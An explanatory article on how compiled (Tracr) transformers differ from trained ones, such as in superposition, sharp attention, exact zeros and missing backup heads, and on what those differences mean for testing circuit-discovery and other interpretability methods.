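# How unrealistic compiled transformers are compared with trained ones, and what that means for testing interpretability methods

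## Compiled transformers and the need for networks with known algorithms

To make a compiled transformer, a person writes an algorithm and a compiler translates it directly, without training, into a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, normally get their weights from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly over many examples until the network does its task well. Nobody chooses the algorithm a trained network ends up with, and it is very hard to recover afterwards.

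Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks produce their outputs internally, build compiled transformers mostly as test cases. They know in advance which algorithm each one implements, so they can check whether a method finds it. But compiled weights are far tidier than learned ones, and it is not obvious how much researchers can learn about a method by testing it on them.

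### The missing answer key

An interpretability method produces an account of how a network works. It might identify three of the network's two hundred components as responsible for a task, or a pattern in the activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) as representing the colour blue. A naturally trained model is trained only to do its task, with no constraints on how it does it, so researchers have no known correct account to compare with the method's. They check the method's account indirectly, for example by testing whether it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs, but a wrong account can pass such checks.

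Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false or unstable. In one case, people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a direction inside the language model BERT, and what the direction seemed to represent differed dramatically depending on which dataset the inputs came from. Some methods for showing which parts of an input mattered produced results that did not depend on the model at all.

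More careful work does not necessarily settle which algorithm a trained network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes successive analyses of networks trained on group operations. In this task, which comes from abstract algebra and which mathematicians understand completely, the network combines two elements to get a third. A 2023 analysis explained the learned algorithm through representation theory. A 2024 analysis called that explanation incomplete and proposed one based on cosets. A third group then found both explanations incomplete and offered a framework that covers the two.

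Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. Instead, they repeatedly found a validation score offered as causal support. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the sample is not representative, but a larger audit of 30 found a similar pattern.

All these cases lack ground truth, the known correct answer against which to score an interpretation. Circuits that people have reverse-engineered by hand in trained networks could provide it, but *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) argues that this takes a lot of labour and that the resulting knowledge can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis. The paper instead proposes writing the algorithm first and building the network from it.

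### Parts, features and interventions

A transformer breaks its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or in small examples single letters) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original input and everything the layers so far have written. If h is the stream entering a block of the network, then

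h′ = h + Attn(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn is an attention layer, MLP is a multilayer perceptron, and h″ goes on to the next block. An early layer can write "this word is a verb" into the stream, for instance, and a much later layer can read it.

An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens, summing to 1, and adds a weighted average of what it reads at those tokens to the residual stream. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends from the last B to the C that followed the earlier B, which lets the model predict another C.

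An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it does not combine information across tokens. For example, it can compute from a token's identity whether the token is a capital letter.

A feature is a variable that a network represents in its activations, such as whether the text is in French. Many neurons (single units in an MLP layer) in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron might fire on both the colour blue and legal citations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart, but reading any one of them then picks up interference from the other two. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition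 is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. For example, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, and the two heads together form a circuit.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation and observing the effect. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Ablating the earlier head in the example should stop the induction head from attending to the right position. An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" with activations patched in from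 "the capital of Italy is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The swap cannot reveal information the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city. The two techniques overlap mechanically, but an interchange intervention usually comes with a prediction of the new output.

### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, adding 1 to the sequence [0, 1] gives [1, 2]. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every element of one sequence with every element of another and returns a grid of true and false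 values, which marks the positions that each position should draw on. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the marked positions. If the grid marks the first position in the first row, the first two in the second row and all three in the third, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20].

Weiss and colleagues do not suggest writing a strong language model in RASP, but small RASP programs do carry over to real networks. They trained a two-layer transformer on one of their tasks to produce both the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. They also found that a transformer trained on a task by ordinary gradient descent occasionally learns the RASP solution.

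Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, takes a RASP program and produces actual weights. It first lays the program out as a graph with one node per operation and lists the values each node could take, which it can do because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each node. It then turns elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, using a library of hand-built parts, and assigns them to layers so that nothing runs before the results it depends on. Finally it fills in the weight matrices. The documentation that DeepMind supplies with the code points out that none of this involves gradient descent. (A later compiler, *ALTA*, also handles loops.)

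### A worked example: frac_prevs

The program that Lindner and colleagues use as their main example, frac_prevs, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages these ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of those positions that contain an "x".

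The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, each with a label because the compiler assigned it. Six hold the identity of the token: a, b, c, x, a padding symbol, or a marker that opens every sequence. Five hold the position, from 0 to 4. Both groups use one-hot encoding, which stores a variable with n possible values in n dimensions, with exactly one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Another dimension always contains 1, as a constant for the layers to use. These twelve dimensions hold the input. The other two start empty and are reserved for is_x and frac_prevs.

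The opening marker is there because an attention head's weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something. When a selector picks no position, the head attends to the marker. This never happens in frac_prevs, where every position selects at least itself.

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. At the "a", the stream begins with a 1 in the dimension for token a, a 1 in the dimension for position 1, a 1 in the constant, and zeros elsewhere. The network has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP:

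- The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because the architecture has to start with one.
- The first MLP layer reads the token's identity and writes is_x, which comes to 1, 0, 0, 1 across the four positions.
- The second attention layer contains the head that carries out the select and the aggregate. It spreads its weight almost exactly evenly over the selected positions, averages is_x over them, and writes the result into the frac_prevs dimension.
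- The second MLP layer does nothing, and the network reads its output from frac_prevs.

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions averaged | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/2 |

A circuit discovery method, an algorithm that searches a network for the circuit behind a behaviour, should identify two of this network's layers, the first MLP layer and the second attention layer. Ablating either of the other two layers changes nothing, while setting the output of the first MLP layer to zero turns all four outputs into 0. An interchange intervention can test which information the attention head reads. On the input a, a, c, x, the values of is_x are 0, 0, 0, 1. Pasting those values into the run on x, a, c, x changes the outputs to 0, 0, 0, 1/4, even though the tokens in the stream have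 not changed. The attention head must therefore be reading is_x and not the token identities, which carry the same information.

Many discovery methods give each component a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit component outscores a randomly chosen component outside the circuit, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would get. frac_prevs has two layers in its circuit and two outside it, which makes four pairs to compare. A method that ranks the first MLP layer top, the idle first attention layer second, the working attention layer third and the idle MLP layer last gets three of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. Nobody can compute AUROC for a trained language model without already knowing its circuit.

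### What a good score would mean

Researchers disagree about how well success on a network like this predicts success on a trained one. In frac_prevs, every variable has its own labelled dimension, and a person can more or less follow the program by looking at the activations, neither of which is true of a language model.

One view is that success on compiled networks should not count as evidence for a method, because the method can succeed by exploiting a tidiness that trained networks do not have. Lindner and colleagues themselves treat a compiled network as a minimum test, which a method ought to pass but which does not validate it. Others think the tidiness can be fixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes one attempt, a benchmark called InterpBench, which retrains Tracr models to bring their weights and activations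 closer to those of naturally trained transformers while keeping the known circuit.

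## How compiled weights and activations differ from trained ones

A compiled network can differ from a trained one in representation (how it stores its variables), in algorithm (the steps it carries out), or in both. Researchers can change a compiled network's representation and keep the answer key, but if they change the algorithm, they need a new key.

### Separate subspaces and one-hot codes

Tracr gives every variable in the program its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and keeps that subspace reserved in every layer, even layers that never use the variable. It encodes a categorical variable as a one-hot vector and stores a numerical variable's value in a single dimension. These encodings line up with the coordinate axes, so each number in the vector has one meaning.

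In frac_prevs, an ordinary token's vector has only three non-zero entries out of 14 after embedding. After the first MLP layer, the network represents whether a token is x in two orthogonal directions, is_x and the dimension for token x, which have the same value at every position.

Trained networks probably use superposition instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and some decoder of a specified type can still recover each one to within a set tolerance. Whether features meet this definition can depend heavily on the type of decoder. Suppose a network stores two features, a and b, in a single number h = a − b. If neither is ever negative and they are rarely non-zero together, a nonlinear decoder that reads a as max(h, 0) and b as max(−h, 0) is nearly always right. The best linear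 decoder explains only half of each feature's variance.

A linear probe, which tries to read a variable from the activations with one linear map, can recover every variable in frac_prevs exactly. A researcher who tests probes on frac_prevs therefore learns nothing about how well they work under interference.

Axis alignment is a separate matter from superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes makes each neuron respond to several features, although no two features overlap. A method that examines one coordinate at a time would therefore succeed on frac_prevs and fail on a rotated copy that runs the same program. (Rotation is also the cheapest remedy for this kind of tidiness.)

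### How much superposition trained models have

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that toy networks show superposition happens in at least some situations. Researchers dispute how far it describes large language models.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for superposition in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the final weight matrix, which holds one vector per token and converts the residual stream into a score for each token. These models must fit more than fifty thousand tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most, so some of the vectors must overlap. The average squared overlap between token vectors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream. Their toy model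 predicts that under strong superposition the width-dependent part of a model's loss should also shrink in proportion to 1/m, which is an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

This is good evidence about the last matrix but weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Vectors spread evenly in all directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the trend does not show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

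Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers used them to extract millions of interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) considers this direct evidence of superposition.

The count may overstate the number of features, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and a dictionary can split one feature into several entries. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

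*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that related features point in similar directions because they share information. This also challenges the usual view that models keep important features nearly perpendicular. The study found the pattern in a fairly small set of features, which it checked against human ratings. If the paper is right, trained networks are even less like frac_prevs, where two variables with identical content have no overlap.

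### MLP layers built as tables

Tracr builds the MLP layer as a lookup table when a program turns one categorical variable into another. If an operation combines two categorical variables, the hidden layer encodes every pair of values. For example, combining the four letters of frac_prevs with its five positions would give 20 pairs, and one hidden neuron would fire only for "c at position 2".

For numerical variables, the first half of the MLP layer sorts the input into intervals and the second half assigns an output to each. The compiler places the intervals around the values that can occur. For example, to count the positions a selector picks, Tracr uses an attention head that attends to those positions and to the opening marker. The head reads a 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else, so if the selector picks w positions, the head outputs 1/(1 + w). The MLP layer then has to turn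 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 back into 0, 1, 2 and 3. It only has to be right at those values, so its output for a value in between, such as an average that a researcher inserts during an ablation, depends on where the compiler happened to draw the intervals.

Every hidden neuron in a compiled network has one meaning. Neurons in trained language models are usually thought to mostly lack this property, but two studies from 2026 complicate that view. One of them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

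*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse learned replacements for MLP layers. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across the full range, because a neuron's weaker activations fell into several unrelated clusters. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, but early layers had few such matches. Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts, such as specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did.

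A trained neuron is often easy to interpret at its highest activations but ambiguous at lower ones. Many methods label a neuron from the inputs that activate it most. This works perfectly on a compiled lookup table, where only one kind of input activates each neuron. Testing on a lookup table therefore cannot show that such a label would cover only part of a trained neuron's behaviour.

It is less clear when training makes neurons share computation, as opposed to storage. Shi and colleagues follow a series of experiments in which a layer of 50 neurons had to compute 100 separate functions, one per input. The first network did better than it would have by computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that its neurons were sharing computation. Later experiments linked this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and without the mixing the network computed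 only half the functions. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the neurons did share computation, with each function using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 functions. Whether neurons share computation seems to depend on the training objective as well as on how crowded the network is.

### Nearly binary attention

An attention head scores each pair of positions as qᵀW_QK k, where q is the residual stream vector at the position that is attending and k is the vector at the position it might attend to. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights. Tracr builds the matrix as

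W_QK = 100 × (W_sel + β · e_one e_bosᵀ).

W_sel gives a score of 1 to every pair that the selector picks and 0 to every other pair. The second term adds β to the opening marker's score from every position, because the constant dimension is 1 everywhere. The vectors e_one and e_bos are the unit vectors for the constant dimension and the marker. Tracr sets β to 1 if the head should always include the marker, and to 1/2 if the marker is only a fallback. The factor of 100 is the default.

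In frac_prevs the marker is a fallback. On the input x, a, c, x, the head at the "a" should select positions 0 and 1:

| | Marker | x (0) | a (1) | c (2) | x (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score before scaling | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after scaling | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | about 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Weight if the factor were 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

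The head averages is_x over these positions and gets 0.5, with negligible error. With a factor of 1 it would get 0.41, because some weight would go to unselected positions, mostly the marker and the "c", where is_x is 0. If the selector had picked nothing, the marker would have received practically all the weight, because its score would have been 50 and the others would have been 0.

Learned heads can spread their attention in any proportions. This is partly a difference of algorithm, since a single RASP selector cannot weigh one word three times as heavily as another. Lindner and colleagues do note that trained models, like compiled ones, sometimes attend to the opening marker by default.

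Sharp attention can make a compiled network harder for some methods to analyze. Attribution patching uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, which avoids running the network once for every swap. When a selector picks exactly one position, the softmax is almost completely flat, so the slope with respect to anything that determines where the head attends is practically zero, even though an actual swap could move all of the attention to another position. A gradient-based method could therefore fail because of the factor of 100, and that failure would be weak evidence of how it performs on a trained model with softer attention.

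### Exact zeros and silent components

The matrix W_QK in frac_prevs has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. The selector fills 15 of them, one for each pair of positions where the second is no later than the first, and the marker term fills one more. The other 180 are exactly zero. The matrix that determines what the head writes has one non-zero entry, which carries is_x into frac_prevs, and the two idle layers write nothing.

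*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin et al., 2024) describes a typical Tracr network as one where most weights and activations are zero and the task uses only a small part of the network. Nothing in gradient descent drives weights to exactly zero, and the paper's histograms of trained weights look quite different from those of Tracr weights.

In a trained network nearly every component has a nonzero output, so a discovery method needs a threshold for how large an output must be to count as part of the circuit. In frac_prevs, any threshold slightly above zero separates the circuit from the rest. Tests on compiled networks therefore barely measure how well a method chooses its threshold.

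The zeros also hide a problem with ablation. For an idle compiled component, replacing the activation with zero, its average or its value on another input has the same effect. Even for a working component, zero tends to be a meaningful value. Setting is_x to 0 makes the rest of frac_prevs compute as if there were no "x", just as pasting in activations from an input without one would.

Zero has no such meaning for most trained neurons. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the point with a scale for interventions. They take two prompts with opposite answers and record a component's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the second minus the first, then setting the activation to v amounts to a dose of

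λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the first prompt's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 substitutes the second prompt's value. For is_x, with values of 1 and 0 on the two prompts, zero ablation is a dose of −1. For a neuron with values of 5 and 3, it is a dose of −4, far beyond what either prompt produces. The dose also varies between pairs of prompts, so the same ablation can be mild on one pair and extreme on another.

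### One component per operation, and no backup

Each operation in a compiled program has one component, and no other component takes over if a researcher removes it. In trained models, other components often do take over. The best-studied case is the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, supply much of the signal for the right name in the output, and earlier researchers documented eight more heads as backups.

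In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in scores, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

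Methods applied only to the intact model mostly miss these backups. Four such methods, including single-head ablation and attribution patching, ranked the backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.67. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head's importance grew after the name movers were removed, which raised the AUROC to 0.94. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Because frac_prevs has no backups, testing on it could not expose this weakness.

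Gupta and colleagues measured how clearly the same circuit is separated from the rest of GPT-2 small. They replaced each component's activation with its activation from a different sentence, and measured the component's effect as how often the answer changed over 10,000 samples. The average effect was 0.028 for components in the published circuit and 0.009 for those outside it. At least a quarter of the circuit's components had effects no larger than the median outside the circuit, about 0.008. These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which had an effect of 0.999 and which the original study of the circuit did not examine. In frac_prevs, components outside the circuit have an effect of exactly zero.

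The small effects may mean that the model spreads the computation across many components, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, or that the published circuit is partly wrong. It is hard to tell which without ground truth.

Researchers also disagree about what backup behaviour is. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components do not switch on when something fails. They already push against an earlier component's signal, in proportion to its strength, and when a researcher removes the signal the push disappears too. In their formula, a component's contribution to the answer is

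E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose given to the earlier component, "own" is a constant, and γ is negative for a component that pushes back. A backup that switched on would show a flat line and then a rise. On true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found roughly straight lines for 68 of 81 components, 52 of them with negative γ. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 small circuit also fitted, all with negative γ. The evidence from the larger models covers one task and components that the researchers picked for having readable outputs, so it may not hold generally. But on either account, ablating one component at a time gives a misleading measure of its importance.

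Not every circuit has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit for recognising living things from four models, then searching again with the same method and finding almost nothing. This is evidence against a compact backup, although many components could still each do a small part of the work.

### No normalisation, one task and exact outputs

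Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which in most language models rescales the residual stream vector before a layer reads it. Contributions to the stream therefore simply add up in a Tracr model, whereas layer normalisation makes the effective size of each contribution depend on all the others. For example, if normalisation only divided the vector by its length, and two components wrote 3 and 4 into separate dimensions, the length would be 5 and the next layer would read 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first component would change these values to 0 and 1, so the second component's contribution would rise from 0.8 to 1 even though its output was still 4.

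This effect can look like backup behaviour, but it does not explain most of the backup behaviour in the cases above. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, and the AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because the importance of other heads grew less. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. Methods that split a model's output into a sum of contributions still have to handle rescaling, and a compiled network cannot be used to test whether they do.

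Each compiled network also performs a single task, whereas predicting the next word involves many. Gupta and colleagues point out that models with one task have too few features to show superposition, so they did not use their benchmark to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Methods tested on single-task networks also never have to separate one circuit from others that use the same components.

A compiled network outputs an exact number or a label. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training pushes those probabilities towards calibration, so that tokens given a 30% chance turn up about 30% of the time. Tracr sets the weights so that the right label wins, without targeting any particular margin. Many discovery methods judge a component by how far removing it shifts the output probabilities, but in a compiled classifier the size of that shift is largely an arbitrary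 result of how the network was built. Lindner and colleagues note that real circuits often contain components that make some tokens a little more likely and others a little less, which RASP cannot describe.

### Where the algorithm differs

Some differences between compiled and trained transformers are only differences of representation. The three lines of code for frac_prevs would still describe the compiled model if someone rotated it, made its variables overlap or replaced its zeros with nonzero values. Adding a backup head, giving attention graded weights across positions or making the network perform several tasks would require a different program.

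A trained network may also solve a task in a way that a programmer would be unlikely to think of. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models doing arithmetic with small sets of neurons that apply heuristics, such as detecting which range a number falls in. A programmer writing addition in RASP would more likely write one general procedure. The compiled model would still use that procedure even if its weights were made to look like trained ones.

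The two kinds of difference can also occur together. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, the network appeared to start storing each token's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the compiler's labels no longer exactly described its intermediate steps.

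## The case that compiled models are too clean to validate methods

The main evidence for a circuit is usually that it correctly predicts what happens when researchers intervene on a network's activations. But researchers define a correct prediction in several ways and use several kinds of ablation, and these choices give different results. As Gupta and colleagues point out, researchers can only choose between them by testing them on networks whose true circuits they know.

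Compiled networks seem to meet this need, but Gupta and colleagues, who built InterpBench, think these networks are the wrong ones for making that choice. Every discovery method has inductive biases, which determine the circuit it picks when the evidence fits more than one. One method may favor circuits with few connections, while another treats an activation of zero as an absence of information. Researchers tune these biases by seeing which ones score best on known circuits. On a compiled network, some biases score well only because of how the compiler builds networks. A researcher who tunes a method on such networks may therefore fit it to the compiler and be unable to tell from the high score. Gupta and colleagues call this a "very concrete threat" to the validity of any evaluation that uses Tracr models.

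### Perfect recovery with zero ablation

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), although the paper was not written to support it. It introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with all of a network's connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, ACDC replaces the activation that passes through and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, it permanently deletes the connection.

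Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks. One computes the same fractions as frac_prevs, and the other reverses a list, so that [0, 3, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 3, 0]. In their main experiments they replaced each activation with its value on another input. They prefer this to using zeros or averages, which earlier researchers had criticised for pushing a network too far from any state it could reach. ACDC did poorly on both networks when the replacement values came from another input, but with zeros it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

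On three tasks in trained language models, zeros made the results worse. The table gives ACDC's AUROC for finding the right connections:

| Task | Network | Values from another input | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of "x" so far | compiled | 0.679 | perfect recovery |
| Reverse a list | compiled | 0.200 | perfect recovery |
| Complete a Python docstring | small trained model | 0.982 | 0.906 |
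| Name a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.869 | 0.539 |

The language-model scores depend on how ACDC measures changes in the output. For the table, it compared the full output probabilities. With a metric specific to each task, zeros still lowered two of the three scores but slightly raised the one for later years, from 0.461 to 0.491. The answer keys for these three tasks are also circuits that people found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues do not consider them fully reliable. Still, a researcher choosing an ablation would have picked zeros based on the compiled networks, but mostly the alternative based on the language models.

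Replacing activations with zeros works so well on compiled networks because an unused connection already carries exactly zero. The replacement changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the connection however low the threshold is.

Constants are probably a large part of the reason for the poor scores with values from another input. The attention head in frac_prevs uses each token's position, but position 2 has the same code on every input. Swapping in the code from another input therefore has no effect, and ACDC deletes a connection that the program needs. List reversal relies on constants even more, because where a token should go depends only on its position and the length of the list. The scoring may also have contributed, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve pessimistically, which lowers the score of a method that returns only a few distinct circuits. A score of 0.200 therefore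 does not necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than guessing. An older method that ranks components by gradients got 0.577 on the same task, although the paper's text ranks ACDC first.

A later method, Edge Pruning, also perfectly recovered the circuits of the same two compiled programs. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. It uses gradient descent to learn a small set of connections to keep. On the compiled programs, they too replaced the removed connections with zeros. On GPT-2 small and CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, they used values from altered inputs instead, because they consider zeros too crude for interpretability. The perfect scores therefore come from a version of Edge Pruning that they did not use on language models.

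### A baseline that checks for non-zero output

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) proposed a method for finding circuits without ablation. It compares positive examples, which require the circuit, with negative examples, which should switch it off. For indirect object identification, a positive example is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". The negative example replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej", so neither of the first two names is clearly right.

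One circuit-finding method trains a sparse autoencoder on attention head outputs and labels each output with the feature that responds most strongly. It then counts, for each head, the labels that appear only in positive examples. A head with many such labels is probably in the circuit.

They also tested the method on four Tracr programs, which reverse a list, compute what fraction of the tokens so far match a given token, sort a list, and sort a list by how often each token occurs. The method reached an AUROC of 1.0 on all four.

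A compiled network runs its one program on every input, so no input can switch it off to provide a negative example. For this test, O'Neill and Bui instead made the negative examples by changing activations directly. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine where it attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it reads. If one of these matrices was all zeros, they added random noise to the vector it produced; otherwise, they set the vector to zero. In the answer key, a component belonged to the circuit if it wrote anything non-zero to the residual stream.

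This procedure practically guarantees the result, because whether the program uses a component determines both its place in the answer key and how it is handled in the negative examples. A used component produces varied vectors in the positive examples and only zeros in the negative ones, so it tends to collect many labels that are unique to the positive examples. An unused component produces the same zero vector in every positive example, so it can have at most one such label.

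A much simpler rule, which scores a component 1 if it ever outputs a nonzero value and 0 otherwise, would do equally well. The answer key defines the circuit the same way, so the rule gets an AUROC of 1.0 without an autoencoder, negative examples or any training.

The rule of selecting every head with non-zero output does no better than chance on a trained model. All 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have non-zero output, so they all get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. The published circuit for indirect object identification has 26 heads, so the rule would include 118 too many.

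O'Neill and Bui say that good performance was expected, since they had corrupted the activations directly. They still take the result as evidence for their explanation of why the method works, which is that circuit heads are active on positive examples and inactive on negative ones. But they imposed that pattern themselves when they made the negative examples.

Their tests on trained models are more informative. With the same settings for every task, the method reached an AUROC of 0.853 on indirect object identification, 0.832 on later years and 0.915 on docstrings. They compared it with a simple baseline that measures how much each head's average output differs between positive and negative examples. With about 500 examples, the baseline reached roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on the first two tasks, so the autoencoder's advantage there was small. On docstrings, the baseline got worse as they added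 examples.

### Neural decompiling of Tracr weights

Training a method on compiled weights deliberately fits it to the compiler. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes a transformer trained to recover a compiled network's RASP program from its weights. The researchers generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines, discarded those that Tracr could not compile properly or quickly, and kept about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as a flat list of numbers, along with the matrix's shape, position in the network and function.

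On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original program. The decompiler may have reached 73% partly by learning which behaviours are common. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% behaved the same as at least one other program, although only about 5% had identical code.

The decompiler could have learned to use regular patterns in the weights, such as those in frac_prevs. The selector's 15 entries in the attention matrix form a triangle in the rows and columns for positions. From enough examples, a decompiler can learn that a triangle means "<=" and a diagonal means "==". It can also learn to recognise the compiler's hand-built parts, which follow the same design each time.

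A trained network might also compare positions, but it would probably use directions that vary between training runs, and no exact zeros would reveal the pattern. The decompiler would still output a short RASP program, even if no such program described the network.

Thurnherr and Riesen present their work as a first step. They acknowledge that compiled weights are very different from trained ones, and that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. They suggest adapting it to compressed Tracr models, whose weights come partly from gradient descent. Their 73% result shows that a network can learn to invert the compiler, which is a different problem from finding an algorithm that a network learned in training.

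### How a sound method can fail on a compiled model

Compiled networks can also make a good method look bad. ACDC's score of 0.200 on list reversal may be an example, since it came from the kind of ablation that worked better on most of the language-model tests.

Sparse autoencoders could fail because a compiled network has too few features. A common type of autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each activation exactly, with a penalty equal to the sum of the coefficients it uses. In frac_prevs, the activation for "c at position 2" has a 1 in the dimension for c and a 1 in the dimension for position 2. If the autoencoder's dictionary has separate entries for the letter and the position, each of length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry of length 1 that points equally along both dimensions lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41.

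There are only 20 combinations of letter and position, so the autoencoder can have a dictionary entry for each. It would then reconstruct the activations perfectly without recovering the program's two variables. In a language model, features combine in far too many ways for a dictionary to list them all, so the autoencoder is more likely to represent them separately.

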